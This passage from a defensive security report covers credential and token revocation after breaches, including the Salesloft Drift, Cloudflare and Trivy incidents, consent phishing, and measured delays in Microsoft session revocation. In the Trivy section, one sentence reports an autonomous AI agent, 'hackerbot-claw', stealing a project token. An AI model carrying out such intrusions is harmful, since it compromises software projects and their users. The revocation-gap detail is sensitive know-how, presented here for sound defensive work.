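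These totals show how much Microsoft had left in place, but they are weak evidence of how much safer it is. Midnight Blizzard needed only one old application, and most of the 1.4 million probably had far less access than that one. The number of remaining applications that can access another tenant with administrator-level rights would be more useful. The closest figure is in the July post, which states that "cross-boundary credential isolation" had reached 98.7%. The post doesn't define the term, but it appears to measure how far Microsoft prevents a credential from one environment from working in another.

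Microsoft also wrote that controls last only if someone validates them continuously, instead of auditing them from time to time. A yearly review might have caught the test application, but applications fall out of use all year, and their permissions remain when their owners leave.

### Salesloft Drift: tokens in a supplier's hands

In August 2025, intruders used stolen tokens to copy data from hundreds of companies that had connected Drift to their systems. Drift is an AI chatbot for company websites made by the sales software firm Salesloft. Many customers had linked it to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records, and Drift held the OAuth tokens issued when each customer approved the link.

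Intruders had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens, according to McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that the intruders used the tokens to export data from Salesforce from 8 August to at least 18 August. Google's researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that they knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The intruders needed neither a flaw in Salesforce nor a mistake by any of these organisations during the attack.

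On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active access and refresh token for Drift. This protected all the Salesforce customers at once, including those who had not yet heard about the problem. But Google dated the last theft two days earlier, so the revocation may have interrupted very little.

That action covered only Salesforce. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that the intruders had also stolen tokens for hundreds of other services that customers could link to Salesloft's products, including Slack, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI. On 9 August, they had used some of these tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens and turned off the link between Workspace and Drift. For the other services, Google told customers to replace the credentials in every one they had connected to Drift.

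A customer could have disconnected Drift from its Salesforce account at any time, but it had no reason to because it couldn't see into Salesloft's development platform, where the attacker stole the tokens. It might have noticed unusual exports by the Drift connection in its Salesforce logs. But Drift had permission to read those records, so the requests would have looked valid unless someone noticed their volume or source.

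In its first notice, on 20 August, Salesloft told customers about a security issue and asked them to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, but didn't tell them that tokens had been stolen. It also indicated at first that customers without a Salesforce link were unaffected. On 28 August, Google advised every Drift customer to treat all tokens connected with the product as potentially compromised. A company that used Drift only with Slack could therefore have spent eight days believing it didn't need to act.

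The advice to reconnect was also risky. On 1 September it was still publicly unclear how the intruders had obtained the tokens, so customers who reconnected were giving Drift new tokens without knowing whether these would be any safer. Salesforce was more cautious and blocked Drift altogether on 28 August.

The intruders had deleted the records of their export jobs, but Salesforce's logs survived, and customers could see much of the activity in them. Google told customers to open a support case with Salesforce to get the specific queries the intruders had run.

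Customers needed to know which data had been stolen because the intruders were searching it for more credentials, such as AWS keys, passwords and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. For example, if a company's client had pasted an AWS key into a support request stored in Salesforce, the intruders could have copied the key. Revoking Drift's token would not have disabled that key, and the company might not have had the right to replace it. The company would have had to find the request and warn the client.

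Companies can prepare by keeping a list of every outside product they have connected, what each can read, and where to revoke its access. They need to revoke it in the service that accepts the token, such as Salesforce or Slack, because the intruder may control the supplier's systems.

### Consent phishing in 2026

Intruders can also get a token by persuading someone to approve an application. The FBI announcement *Malicious Cyber Actors Gain Access to Victim Accounts Through Consent Phishing* (1 September 2026) describes a campaign that began in late 2025 against prominent people, their families and their acquaintances. The attackers posed as government officials, journalists or event organisers and sent links to personal accounts, often through a messaging app.

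The link leads to a real sign-in page run by a company such as Microsoft or Google. After signing in, the victim sees a request to let an application read their email and files. The attackers control this application and may have named it after a file-sharing or identity-checking service. If the victim agrees, the attackers get lasting access without learning the password. Multi-factor authentication doesn't prevent this, because the victim completes it.

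Victims have to remove the malicious application in their account's security settings. The FBI warns that they may instead change their password and think they have solved the problem.

Under Microsoft's rules, a password change revokes tokens from a password sign-in, except for applications that have their own secret, as many web applications do. At Google, a password change ends an application's access to Gmail but not necessarily to other data. Removing the application works in either case, so it is the safer advice.

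*The Current Landscape of OAuth Attacks* (Kaleli, Marty and colleagues, 22 October 2026), from Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, reached similar conclusions. It found that attackers abuse OAuth less often than they use ordinary phishing, but that stolen tokens can keep working after a password reset and the registration of new sign-in methods. A token may also let the attacker move into other services connected to the same account. The team reported that attackers were speeding up this work with ready-made phishing kits and with language models that imitate well-known brands.

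The FBI's *Kali365 Phishing-as-a-Service Kit Hijacks Microsoft 365 Access Tokens* described one such kit, a subscription service first seen in April 2026 that lets people with little technical skill capture Microsoft 365 tokens without asking the victim to consent to a malicious application. For a victim of this kit, revoking sessions matters more than looking for an unfamiliar application. A defender who isn't sure which method the attacker used should do both.

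To prevent consent phishing, Kaleli and colleagues recommend that administrators approve applications before employees can use them. These reviews add work for administrators and delay employees, who may look for ways around them. A company could reduce the burden by approving a short list of common applications in advance and reviewing only the others.

The defaults have also become stricter. Most business platforms used to let employees approve outside applications themselves. According to Okta's *Why attackers keep winning with consent phishing*, Microsoft announced it would reverse this default for new applications by the end of August 2025. Salesforce announced that from the end of September 2025 its users could no longer approve connected applications that their company had not installed.

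Stricter consent rules apply only to new approvals, so administrators who tighten them still have to review every approval that employees gave under the old rules. Researchers at the cloud security company Wiz found seven malicious applications, some dating back to 2019, that used lookalike Cyrillic letters to imitate Microsoft services. The applications had affected more than 50 organisations, according to Expert Insights' *Malicious OAuth Apps Target Microsoft Entra ID Users In Phishing Campaign*.

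## Rotating every secret without missing one: Cloudflare and Trivy

Besides removing what an intruder added, defenders have to replace every secret the intruder could have copied. A large company may have thousands of secrets, managed by many teams. This rotation can fail if defenders miss a secret, as Cloudflare did in 2023. It can also fail if they replace secrets in an order that lets the intruder copy the new ones, as probably happened to the security scanner Trivy in 2026.

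### The four credentials Cloudflare left

Cloudflare, which runs a global network that delivers and protects websites, uses an outside company, Okta, as an identity provider. In October 2023 an intruder got into Okta's customer support system and read files customers had uploaded with their support requests. One request, from a Cloudflare employee, apparently contained a session token, which keeps a user signed in. Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues (2023) reported in *How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise* that the intruder used the token on 18 October to enter Cloudflare's part of Okta with administrator rights.

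Cloudflare detected the intrusion more than 24 hours before Okta told it about the breach. Zaman and colleagues wrote that the company had stopped the intruder before they could establish persistence. But the breach had also exposed thousands of Cloudflare's credentials, and the intruder could return with any that still worked.

Cloudflare meant to rotate every secret, but it missed one service token and three service accounts because staff wrongly believed they were unused, according to Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*. Most of these credentials gave access to Atlassian products: Jira (bug tracking), Confluence (the internal wiki) and Bitbucket (source code).

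| Credential | What it opened | What the intruder did |
|---|---|---|
| Token for Moveworks, an outside service | Remote access to the Atlassian system | Got through Cloudflare's gateway |
| Account for Smartsheet, an outside application | Jira, with administrator rights | Read tickets and wiki pages, created a user and installed malware |
| Bitbucket account | Source code | Viewed 120 code repositories |
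| AWS account | A separate environment with no customer data | Entered it on the first day |

The intruder began trying the credentials on 14 November, 27 days after the Okta breach. Over the next few days they opened 202 wiki pages and 36 of Cloudflare's roughly two million Jira tickets. Some of the tickets dealt with secret rotation and Cloudflare's response to the Okta breach, so the intruder may have learned how the defenders were working.

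On 16 November the intruder used the Smartsheet account to create an Atlassian user that looked like an ordinary employee. They added it to several groups so they would still have access if Cloudflare removed the Smartsheet account. On 22 November they installed Sliver, a remote-control program, on the Atlassian server.

Cloudflare's security team received an automatic alert at 16:00 UTC on 23 November, two minutes after the intruder added the Smartsheet account to an administrators' group. Staff deactivated that account at 16:35, and found and deactivated the fallback user at 17:23. Sliver stayed on the server until 11:59 the next day. The intruder's last known activity was at 10:44 that morning, about 18 hours after staff deactivated the Smartsheet account. With the fallback user and Sliver in place, rotating the four forgotten credentials would no longer have been enough to shut the intruder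 out.

### What Cloudflare replaced afterwards

Between 27 November and 5 January, much of Cloudflare's technical staff worked on a clean-up called "Code Red". They rotated every production credential (more than 5,000) and examined 4,893 systems for signs of the intruder. They also reimaged and restarted every machine in the global network.

The intruder had copied 76 code repositories onto the Atlassian server. Cloudflare couldn't confirm whether the copies had left its network, so it assumed they had and rotated the secrets in them, including strongly encrypted ones. Staff also searched Jira tickets for secrets pasted into them.

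The intruder had tried and failed to reach a server connected to a new data centre in São Paulo. Cloudflare sent the data centre's equipment back to the manufacturers, who found nothing wrong with it, but Cloudflare replaced it anyway. The evidence hardly required the replacement, though the disruption was presumably small because the data centre was not yet in use.

Cloudflare missed four of the thousands of credentials exposed in October. Those four made the intrusion possible, and Cloudflare responded to it by rotating more than 5,000 credentials. Some accounts of the breach mistakenly combine the two rotations and say that Cloudflare missed four credentials out of 5,000.

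The later rotation took a lot of work, but staff replaced every production credential, so they didn't have to judge which ones were exposed or in use. That kind of judgment had gone wrong in October. Believing that nobody uses a credential is a good reason to revoke it. If a program does still use it, the program fails and its owner complains, which is much better than learning about the credential from an intruder.

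### How small the error rate has to be

Rotating every secret is hard even when staff are unlikely to miss any particular one. Suppose a company has 5,000 secrets, and its staff have the same small chance, p, of missing each one. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing none is (1 − p)^5,000.

| Chance of missing each secret | Average number missed | Chance of missing none |
|---|---|---|
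| 0.1% | 5 | 0.7% |
| 0.01% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 0.001% | 0.05 | 95% |

When thousands of credentials need rotating, even a 0.1% error rate almost guarantees that at least one will be missed. Cloudflare's error rate in October may have been close to that. It missed four credentials and said only that "thousands" had been exposed, but if there were 4,000, the rate was 0.1%.

It is unrealistic to assume that staff miss each secret independently, because one mistake can affect many secrets. Cloudflare's staff, for example, left out all four credentials for the same reason. Suppose instead that the 5,000 secrets belong to 100 systems with 50 secrets each, and that staff have a 0.1% chance of forgetting each system entirely. They still miss five secrets on average, but the chance of missing none rises to about 90%. When they fail, they leave at least 50 secrets unrotated.

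Staff are most likely to overlook an old credential whose owner has left, and nobody is watching that credential for misuse.

A second check that catches 90% of the misses would cut the error rate from 0.1% to 0.01% and raise the chance of a complete rotation from 0.7% to 61%. But this only works if the second checker has different information. A colleague who uses the same inventory and makes the same assumptions about which accounts are unused will probably miss the same secrets.

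A list of working credentials and their ages, like AWS's credential report, gives an independent check on the rotation, because no exposed credential issued before the breach should still be on it. Such a list would probably have drawn attention to the Smartsheet account, if Atlassian's software recorded the age of its password or token.

### Trivy's token and the rotation that followed

Trivy is a free program that scans software for known weaknesses. The company Aqua Security maintains it on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. Many other projects run Trivy automatically each time they build their software. These automated runs, called workflows, often have access to passwords and cloud keys, so an attacker who tampers with Trivy can collect those secrets from the projects that run it.

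On 27 February 2026 an intruder exploited a mistake in one of Trivy's workflows and stole a token belonging to aqua-bot, Aqua's automation account. At least 33 workflows used the token, and it probably allowed changes across all of Aqua's open-source projects, according to *20 Days Later* (Proulx, 2026). The intruder deleted all 178 of Trivy's releases and published a malicious add-on for a code editor (Hirschberg, 2026, *When Your Friend’s House Burns Down Twice*).

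Aqua disclosed the theft on 1 March and rotated its credentials. Its advisory GHSA-69fq-xp46-6x23, *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (GitHub, 2026), describes the rotation as "not atomic" because Aqua didn't revoke all the credentials at the same moment. The rotation took a few days, during which the attacker could have used a token that still worked to copy the new secrets.

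The advisory presents this as a possibility, and the other evidence is mixed. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) says the rotation was "not fully comprehensive" and left the attacker with credentials that still worked, which sounds more like an omission. Proulx at first reported that Aqua had never replaced the aqua-bot token, then corrected the report. Scheduled jobs that relied on the token had started failing at about 06:08 UTC on 28 February and recovered on the evening of 1 March, as they would if someone had replaced it. Proulx considered it an open question how the attacker got back in.

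A timeline from the maintainers' audit logs, reproduced on Robert's personal blog, puts the mass deletion of releases at 00:14 UTC on 1 March, about 18 hours after the jobs began to fail. If both timelines are right, the intruder still had a working credential after the rotation began.

Aqua may have both missed a credential and rotated the others in the wrong order. If it overlooked one credential, or rotated it late, the attacker could have used it to read the replacements for the others. It therefore seems likely that the attacker captured the new secrets, but nobody has publicly confirmed it. Hirschberg also attributes the February theft to an autonomous AI agent called hackerbot-claw and the March attacks to a group called TeamPCP, so stolen credentials may have changed hands in between.

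### The attacks of 19 and 22 March

On 19 March the attacker used aqua-bot to publish a malicious release of Trivy, version 0.69.4. They also tampered with trivy-action and setup-trivy, two components that other projects use to run Trivy in their workflows. Projects usually choose a version of these components by its tag, a label that points to a particular copy of the code. Someone with enough access can point a tag to different code without changing the tag's name.

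According to the GitHub advisory, the attacker moved 76 of trivy-action's 77 tags and all seven of setup-trivy's. But Proulx counted 75 of 76 for trivy-action, and Aqua's running statement gives 76 in some places and 75 in another.

A workflow that used an altered tag first ran malware that collected the workflow's secrets, then ran the normal scan, so the results looked ordinary. The malicious release was available for about three hours and the altered trivy-action tags for about 12 hours. CERT-EU believes the European Commission's stolen AWS key was among the secrets taken through Trivy.

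Aqua Security removed the malicious versions, but on 22 March the attacker published two more through Docker Hub, a site that distributes packaged software, and later that day made some of Aqua's internal code repositories public. Aqua said this confirmed that the attacker had regained access after the first containment effort.

According to the advisory, the attacker used separately stolen Docker Hub credentials for the new versions. These may have come from the attack three days earlier, since Proulx found that the malicious build on 19 March had access to Aqua's Docker Hub token. Defenders therefore need to map exposed credentials again after each new attack, instead of just finishing the list they made after the first theft.

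Proulx also found that Aqua had not replaced a key it had used since 2019 to sign some of Trivy's installation packages. The malicious build had access to this key too. The attacker could have used it to make a malicious package look genuine, though not to get back into GitHub.

The Trivy team later announced a complete reset. In *Trivy Security incident 2026-03-19 conclusion* (itaysk, 2026), a maintainer apologised to users and wrote that all previously issued credentials had stopped working.

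### Why the credential that reads the others must go first

Suppose an intruder has stolen a build token, a publishing password and a cloud key from a software company. The build token can change workflows, so whoever holds it can read any secret the workflows use, including the other two. Neither the password nor the key can be used to read the other secrets. The table compares two orders for rotating the three, assuming that the intruder keeps checking for new secrets.

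| After step | Build token last | What the intruder can use | Build token first | What the intruder can use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | All three secrets | – | All three secrets |
| 1 | Replace the publishing password | Build token, new password, cloud key | Revoke the build token | Old password, cloud key |
| 2 | Replace the cloud key | Build token, new password, new key | Replace the publishing password | Cloud key |
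| 3 | Revoke the build token | New password, new key | Replace the cloud key | Nothing |

A checklist would show both rotations as complete, since the staff do the same three jobs in each. But if they rotate the build token last, the intruder ends up with two working secrets that the company believes are safe. The same danger arises when defenders wait between the two resets of Active Directory's krbtgt account.

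Defenders can work out the order of rotation by listing which other secrets each credential can read or create. They start with any credential that gives access to others, and issue its replacement only after the old one has stopped working. They also need to check that the intruder hasn't left a modified workflow, which could leak the new secrets even after the build token stops working.

Sometimes no credential is safe to replace first. If the cloud key also gave access to the build token's replacement, the intruder could use either credential to recover the other, so the company would have to revoke both before issuing anything new. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* recommends handling all credentials this way after a compromise. Hirschberg, whose company maintains another open-source security tool, gives the same advice and tells projects to accept the downtime.

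Hirschberg also argues that an incomplete rotation is worse than none because it creates a false sense of security. This seems too strong, since replacing half the secrets may still take useful access away from the intruder. The harm comes when the organisation stops looking because it thinks it has finished.

The normal advice for a leaked secret is to replace it before revoking it. *Credential Remediation Is Slow When You Don't Know What Will Break* (The Hacker News, 2026), written by the security company GitGuardian, tells teams to "revoke last, never first". They create a replacement, store it in a vault (a protected store for secrets), switch every program over to it, watch for problems, and then revoke the original.

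This works well when a developer has accidentally published a key that can't be used to read its replacement, although anyone who finds the key can use it until the last step. It is dangerous when an intruder may be able to read the vault or the workflows that use it. Before choosing an order, responders should determine who could read the new secret when they create it. If they can't, they should revoke the old secret first.

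### Why organisations put off rotation

Revoking first can stop a business from working, and many organisations are slow to replace even secrets that have leaked in public. GitGuardian, which scans public code on GitHub for passwords, keys and tokens, retested credentials that it had found and confirmed as working in 2022. *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that just over 64% still worked in January 2026, compared with nearly 70% a year earlier.

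The rate was even higher for newer leaks. GitGuardian reports that 77% of secrets found in 2025 still worked. If the two groups are comparable, about a quarter of leaked secrets stop working fairly quickly, and only another 13 in every 100 stop over the next three years. An organisation that doesn't replace a leaked secret soon will probably leave it in place for a long time.

GitGuardian sells products for finding and managing secrets, so it has an interest in making the problem look serious. The 64% figure is a fairly direct measurement, since a credential either works or doesn't, but it covers only secrets leaked on public GitHub that GitGuardian could test. Some probably belong to abandoned projects, and GitGuardian's own risk model rates about 10% of working secrets as having little impact. Companies responding to a known intruder would presumably do much better.

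GitGuardian's explanation for the delay is plausible. A security engineer can see that a leaked key works but often doesn't know which programs depend on it. The developers who do know have other work, and an alert with little more than a file name is easy to put off. Revoking the key could cause an immediate, visible outage, while the theft might never happen, so teams often choose to do nothing.

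Secrets are harder to replace when they have been copied. GitGuardian analysed data from 6,943 machines infected in Shai-Hulud 2, an attack that stole secrets through tampered software packages, and found that each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine. When staff replace a secret, they have to update every copy that a program relies on. Old copies in logs or chat messages don't need updating, but an intruder can still use them if the company forgot to revoke the secret.

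Companies can make emergency rotation less frightening by practising it. If a service lets staff deactivate a key temporarily, they can turn it off for an hour on a quiet day, see what fails, and record which programs use the key and who can repair them. Doing this for the first time during an intrusion is much riskier, because turning the key back on would also restore the intruder's access.

GitGuardian's routine procedure ends by confirming that the old secret no longer works, and this step is just as useful after a breach. If Cloudflare had tried every credential on its October list, including those it had decided to skip, it would have found the four that still worked. GitGuardian says it has no automatic check for 46% of critical leaked secrets, so staff would have to test those by hand or query the system that issued them.

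### Short-lived credentials

Companies can also reduce the number of secrets they need to rotate. A workflow can prove its identity each time it runs and receive a short-lived credential, instead of storing a permanent cloud key. GitGuardian recommends this approach wherever possible, and Aqua said after the attacks that it was moving away from long-lived tokens.

This helps most with the risk of missing a secret. If the company in the earlier calculation replaced 4,800 of its 5,000 permanent secrets with short-lived ones, it would have only 200 left to rotate. With the same independent 0.1% chance of missing each, its chance of missing none would rise from 0.7% to about 82%. If Cloudflare's four forgotten credentials had expired after an hour, they would have been useless long before 14 November.

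An intruder can still steal a short-lived credential and use it before it expires. CircleCI, which runs automated builds for software developers, describes such a case in *Reminder* (2026). While helping a customer investigate suspicious activity, the company found that the malicious version of Trivy had taken a temporary AWS credential from a build, and that someone had then used it to access the customer's AWS resources.

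An hour may also be long enough to create a permanent access key or a new administrator, so companies should limit what these credentials can do as well as how long they last. For example, a workflow that only uploads finished software doesn't need permission to create users.

Short-lived credentials help less with the problem of order, because an intruder who can change a workflow can make it request a new credential every time it runs. Even with short-lived credentials, Trivy's defenders would still have needed to remove the attacker's ability to change workflows before trusting any credential those workflows received.

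Some permanent secrets will remain because some outside products accept nothing else and the system that issues temporary credentials needs its own signing key. A company with 200 permanent secrets can assign each one an owner and practise replacing it, which is hardly realistic with 5,000.

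## Ending sessions that are still live

Defenders can revoke an intruder's tokens, receive a success message, and still see the intruder reading mail several minutes later. The command reaches the identity provider, but a different system serves the mail and may receive notice of the revocation late or not at all. Wes (2026), in *The Token Was Not a Session. It Was a Signing Dependency*, calls this a containment gap.

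An intruder can use those minutes to set up more lasting access. The Hacker News' *Microsoft 365 Token-Replay Attacks Compromise 97 Accounts at 79 Organizations* (2026) reports that the attackers also registered 48 devices of their own in Entra ID. Defenders should therefore search again for new devices, accounts and keys once the session has actually ended.

### Why a revoked session keeps working

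A service usually checks an Entra ID access token's signature and expiry time itself, without contacting Entra ID. Microsoft sets each token's lifetime at random, usually between 60 and 90 minutes, so ERNW puts the gap between revocation and expiry at up to 90 minutes. If Entra ID issued a token at 13:58 and an administrator disabled the account at 14:00, the token might work until 15:28.

A service could instead check every token it receives with the identity provider. OAuth's standard method for this is introspection, but Microsoft doesn't support it because each request would need an extra call to Entra ID. Some other systems use reference tokens, which are handles that a service has to look up. The issuer can cancel a reference token by deleting its record (Parecki, 2026, *Global Token Revocation*). Both methods make every service depend on reaching the identity provider, which is a real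 drawback for a large company.

Applications can also run their own sessions, as federated services do. In Parecki's example, an employee signs in to a chat application through the company's identity provider. The chat application's server then issues its own tokens, and defenders have to revoke them on that server.

Changes to permissions take time to spread, too. AWS warns that a change to a user, role or policy may not reach all of its servers at once, so a request can succeed shortly after defenders remove the permission for it. Restoring access can also be slow. ERNW found that when an administrator re-enabled a disabled Microsoft account, Entra ID issued new tokens immediately, but it took at least 15 minutes before services treated the account as active again. An administrator who disables the wrong account therefore can't undo the mistake quickly.

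### Continuous Access Evaluation

Microsoft addresses the first of these problems with Continuous Access Evaluation (CAE), which it made generally available in January 2022. Entra ID notifies a service of an event affecting a user, and the service rejects tokens that it would otherwise accept until they expired. CAE is an exception to CISA's statement that nobody can revoke a Microsoft 365 access token.

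Suppose an administrator revokes all of an employee's refresh tokens while Outlook is open. Entra ID notifies Exchange Online, which refuses Outlook's next request. The employee then has to sign in again through Entra ID so that Outlook can get a new token. An intruder with a copy of Outlook's token is also refused, and can't sign in again without the password and a second factor.

Entra ID sends these notices when someone deletes or disables an account, changes or resets its password, or revokes its refresh tokens. It also sends one when Microsoft's risk detection rates the user as high risk. It does not send one when someone removes an administrator's role, but ERNW argues that it should.

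Microsoft lets some of these tokens last up to 28 hours because a service can reject them early. NIST and CISA recommend one hour. The longer lifetime seems a poor choice when nobody has noticed the theft, since nothing triggers an early rejection. Administrators can reduce the lifetime to 60–90 minutes and keep early rejection by setting how often users must sign in again.

### ERNW's tests

ERNW researcher Niklas Kerner first tested how many Microsoft services support CAE. Kerner used several Microsoft programs to request access tokens for every known Microsoft service and obtained them for 780. Of these tokens, 40 were encrypted and could not be read. Of the other 740, 33 (about 4.5%) contained the marker that shows CAE support.

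That percentage understates coverage for most employees, because the 33 include Exchange, SharePoint, Teams and Microsoft Graph. Coverage is more worrying for administrators, because ERNW could not identify support in Azure Resource Manager, which controls a customer's cloud servers, or in Key Vault, which stores secrets. An intruder working in either can probably continue until the token expires.

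ERNW then measured how quickly the four main services reject a token. A script made a request with a test account's token every 10 seconds while the researcher triggered an event by hand in Microsoft's administration pages, and it recorded the time to the first refusal. ERNW tested each of eight events three times at each service.

SharePoint and Teams usually took about 10 to 30 seconds. Microsoft Graph took from 10 seconds to 5 minutes, and Exchange typically took about 5 minutes. The table gives the typical results for five of the events.

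| Event | SharePoint and Teams | Microsoft Graph | Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator deletes the account | 10–40 seconds | 10–40 seconds | 10–40 seconds |
| Administrator disables the account | 10–30 seconds | 20 seconds to 2 minutes | Up to 5 minutes |
| User changes the password | 10–30 seconds | Mostly 10–30 seconds, once 5 minutes | Mostly about 5 minutes |
| Administrator resets the password | Mostly 20–40 seconds | Often 2–5 minutes | Often 2–5 minutes |
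| Administrator revokes all refresh tokens | Mostly 10–20 seconds | Mostly about 5 minutes | Mostly about 5 minutes |

Revoking refresh tokens was among the slowest measures to take effect at Graph and Exchange. Deleting the account was the fastest way to stop someone reading mail, but saving four minutes would seldom justify deleting an employee's account. The differences between measures are also uncertain, because each test had only three runs.

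Some changes that defenders might expect to end a session did not end it. When the test user removed a second sign-in method and added it again, the token kept working. So in the invented example at the start of this report, removing the intruder's phone would probably not end a session already opened with it. If the user already had a high-risk rating, a new high-risk rating also did not end access, even after 20 minutes.

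Rules about network location took effect immediately. ERNW requested a token inside its company network and then used it from a home connection, where all four services rejected it. The same token still worked on the company network. Such a rule would stop an attacker who uses a stolen token from another network, but not one who works through an infected office computer.

ERNW's figures may be too low for an eviction, because some services accepted further requests after the first refusal. ERNW suggests that this happens because several servers handle the requests and don't all receive the change at the same time. An intruder whose program keeps sending requests might get a few more through.

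### Tokens that the intruder requests

A larger gap remains because the program that requests a token decides whether the token supports CAE. An intruder with a stolen refresh token can request an ordinary access token, one without CAE support. Revoking the refresh token prevents further requests, but the ordinary token the intruder already has may last up to 90 minutes. Microsoft's own pages often use ordinary tokens too. When ERNW opened the Entra administration site, it saw an ordinary token for Microsoft Graph, although Graph supports CAE.

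Sources disagree on whether services that support CAE reject ordinary tokens before they expire. According to ERNW, they don't. But Fabian Bader, a researcher whose earlier work ERNW cites, found that Graph rejected some ordinary tokens after an administrator deleted or disabled the account. Bader made only one series of measurements, and Microsoft may have changed its systems since. It makes sense to disable the account as well as revoke its tokens, and still plan for 90 minutes of continued access.

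Microsoft also sells Token Protection, which is meant to stop a stolen refresh token from working on another device. ERNW was able to partly bypass it in Microsoft's recommended configuration. Third-party services have less protection because Microsoft gives them no public way to receive its CAE notices. They can benefit indirectly if a customer routes its staff's traffic through Microsoft's Global Secure Access network.

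ERNW tested only users' tokens, so its timings don't apply to an application that signs in with its own secret.

### CISA's two red-team exercises

In August 2026 CISA published advisory AA26-237A, *A Tale of Two SOCs*, about two exercises in which its red team acted as an intruder. (A SOC, or security operations centre, is the team that watches for attacks.) Organisation A provides government services and Organisation B is a water utility. Security Magazine's *Red Team Discoveries Support Organizations in Assessing Risk* (2026) reports that both had asked for the tests. WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* reports that CISA ran them at the same time with nearly identical methods.

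At Organisation A, the red team found a web application that still had its default passwords. They used it to send phishing emails from an internal address and took over four workstations. The organisation's tools raised alerts, but staff did not act on them amid thousands of false alarms. The red team then took control of the whole Windows domain. They also found AWS keys with no expiry date and used them to reach one of the organisation's most sensitive systems.

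Organisation B did much better at first. Three employees clicked malicious links, and staff cut off the red team by isolating their workstations after about 10, two and 20 minutes. CISA then had the organisation's IT staff run the red team's program on a chosen computer, so that the exercise could continue as if an intruder had got in. eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes how the team took over the domain from there, using a service account password it found in plain text.

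The team also reached Organisation B's cloud tenant and found an application with very broad permissions. The team could have used it to retrieve every user's email while connecting from the public internet. Isolating more computers on the utility's network would not have prevented this.

Expert Insights' *CISA Red Team Reached Two Cloud Tenants Despite Very Different SOC Maturity* (2026) reports CISA's finding that neither organisation had mature procedures for revoking stolen access and refresh tokens. Cloud access therefore remained available even after defenders had contained the intruder elsewhere. The finding is general and includes no measured delay like ERNW's. Organisation B responded quickly, but the later access came from the foothold its staff had provided, so its case does not show that a token still worked after a workstation was isolated.

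IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) describes a case at Organisation A. The red team found an application that could read and write mail, then moved to the application owner's computer. There it stole the owner's primary refresh token, which Windows uses to get tokens for many programs. It used this token to add a new secret to the application and read mail, including the security team's.

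The account of this step relies on IntelFusions' summary of the advisory, since Expert Insights and eWeek don't mention it in theirs. It is plausible because application owners can add secrets, and revoking the owner's tokens would not have removed the new secret.

CISA recommends that organisations automate the revocation of stolen tokens. According to IntelFusions, CISA also advises them to write down the procedure and rehearse it.

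### Temporary AWS sessions

Temporary AWS credentials can outlast the access key a program used to get them, by up to 36 hours if they belong to the same user as the key. A program can also use a key to open a role session, which can last up to 12 hours, depending on the role's settings.

AWS has no command that cancels an individual temporary credential, but it checks the credential's permissions on every request, so defenders can make the credential useless by denying those permissions. For a role, the AWS console has an option to revoke active sessions, which attaches a policy that denies everything to any session that began before a cut-off time. Newer sessions work normally. The console sets the cut-off about 30 seconds in the future to give the policy time to spread.

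Suppose an intruder uses a stolen key at 09:00 to open a 12-hour session in a backup role. The defenders delete the key at 09:30, but the session could last until 21:00. If they revoke the role's sessions at 09:40, the intruder's session stops within a minute or so. The backup program's session also stops, so the program has to open a new one.

Defenders should close the intruder's way into the role before they revoke its sessions. If the role's trust policy still includes the intruder's own AWS account, the intruder can open a new session after the revocation. The intruder can also get back in if two roles can open sessions in each other and defenders revoke only one role's sessions at a time.

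Denying a user all permissions, as the UK Ministry of Justice does, also disables temporary credentials issued for that user. It doesn't stop a role session that the user opened earlier, because the session's permissions come from the role. Defenders need to check CloudTrail for every role the user assumed and revoke each role's sessions.

### What the revocation standards cover

A company may use dozens of services from different suppliers, so one standard way to end a person's access to all of them would help. Three existing or proposed standards partly meet this need.

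RFC 7009, published in 2013, defines a request that an application can send to the issuing server to revoke a token, for example when a user signs out. The request must include the token, and defenders seldom have a copy of the one an intruder is using. The issuing server also doesn't notify the services that accept the token, so, as ERNW points out, the method is effective only for refresh tokens and reference tokens. The server sends the same success response if the token was already invalid, so the response is weak evidence that anything has changed.

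Shared security signals are messages between organisations about events such as a revoked session or a changed password. The OpenID Foundation publishes the main specifications, the Shared Signals Framework and the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile, and Microsoft based CAE on the profile. These signals can reach the services that RFC 7009 doesn't cover. But both sides must set up the connection beforehand, and the receiving organisation decides what to do with each message.

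Parecki's Global Token Revocation draft covers applications that issue their own tokens, like the chat application. An identity provider or security tool sends the application a request that names a user instead of a token. The application must revoke all of that user's refresh tokens and make the user sign in again before it issues new ones. The draft recommends invalidating the user's access tokens too, but doesn't require it because some systems can't.

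Under the draft, a success reply means only that the application has started revoking access. The application may send a shared signal when it has finished, but doesn't have to, so a security team may get no confirmation that access has ended. The February 2026 version of the draft was still a work in progress and was due to expire on 29 August.

| | What the request identifies | What may keep working |
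|---|---|---|
| RFC 7009 | One token | Access tokens that services check themselves |
| Shared signals | An event affecting a user, session or device | Sessions at services that don't receive the message or don't act on it |
| Global Token Revocation (draft) | One user at one application | Access tokens that the application can't cancel |

### Measuring the delay

A success message doesn't prove that sessions have ended, so a company should measure, before any intrusion, how long its own sessions survive. ERNW's method is a good basis, but the test should continue past the first refused request and record the last one that the service accepts.

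1. Create a test account with no access to real data, and list the services and cloud roles to test.
2. Sign in to each service, and save the session or access token. Where possible, test both an ordinary token and one that supports CAE.
3. Send each service a harmless read request every 10 seconds, always with the saved token. Stop the test program from renewing it, since a new token would spoil the result.
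4. Give one revocation command and note the exact time.
5. Keep sending requests until the longest possible lifetime has passed, and record which ones succeed.
6. Try to get a new access token with the old refresh token. This should fail.
7. Repeat the test for each command the company would use in an emergency, with a fresh sign-in each time.

The table shows what a company might find after revoking the test account's tokens and the AWS role's sessions. The company stops the test after 30 hours.

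| Session | First refusal | Last accepted request |
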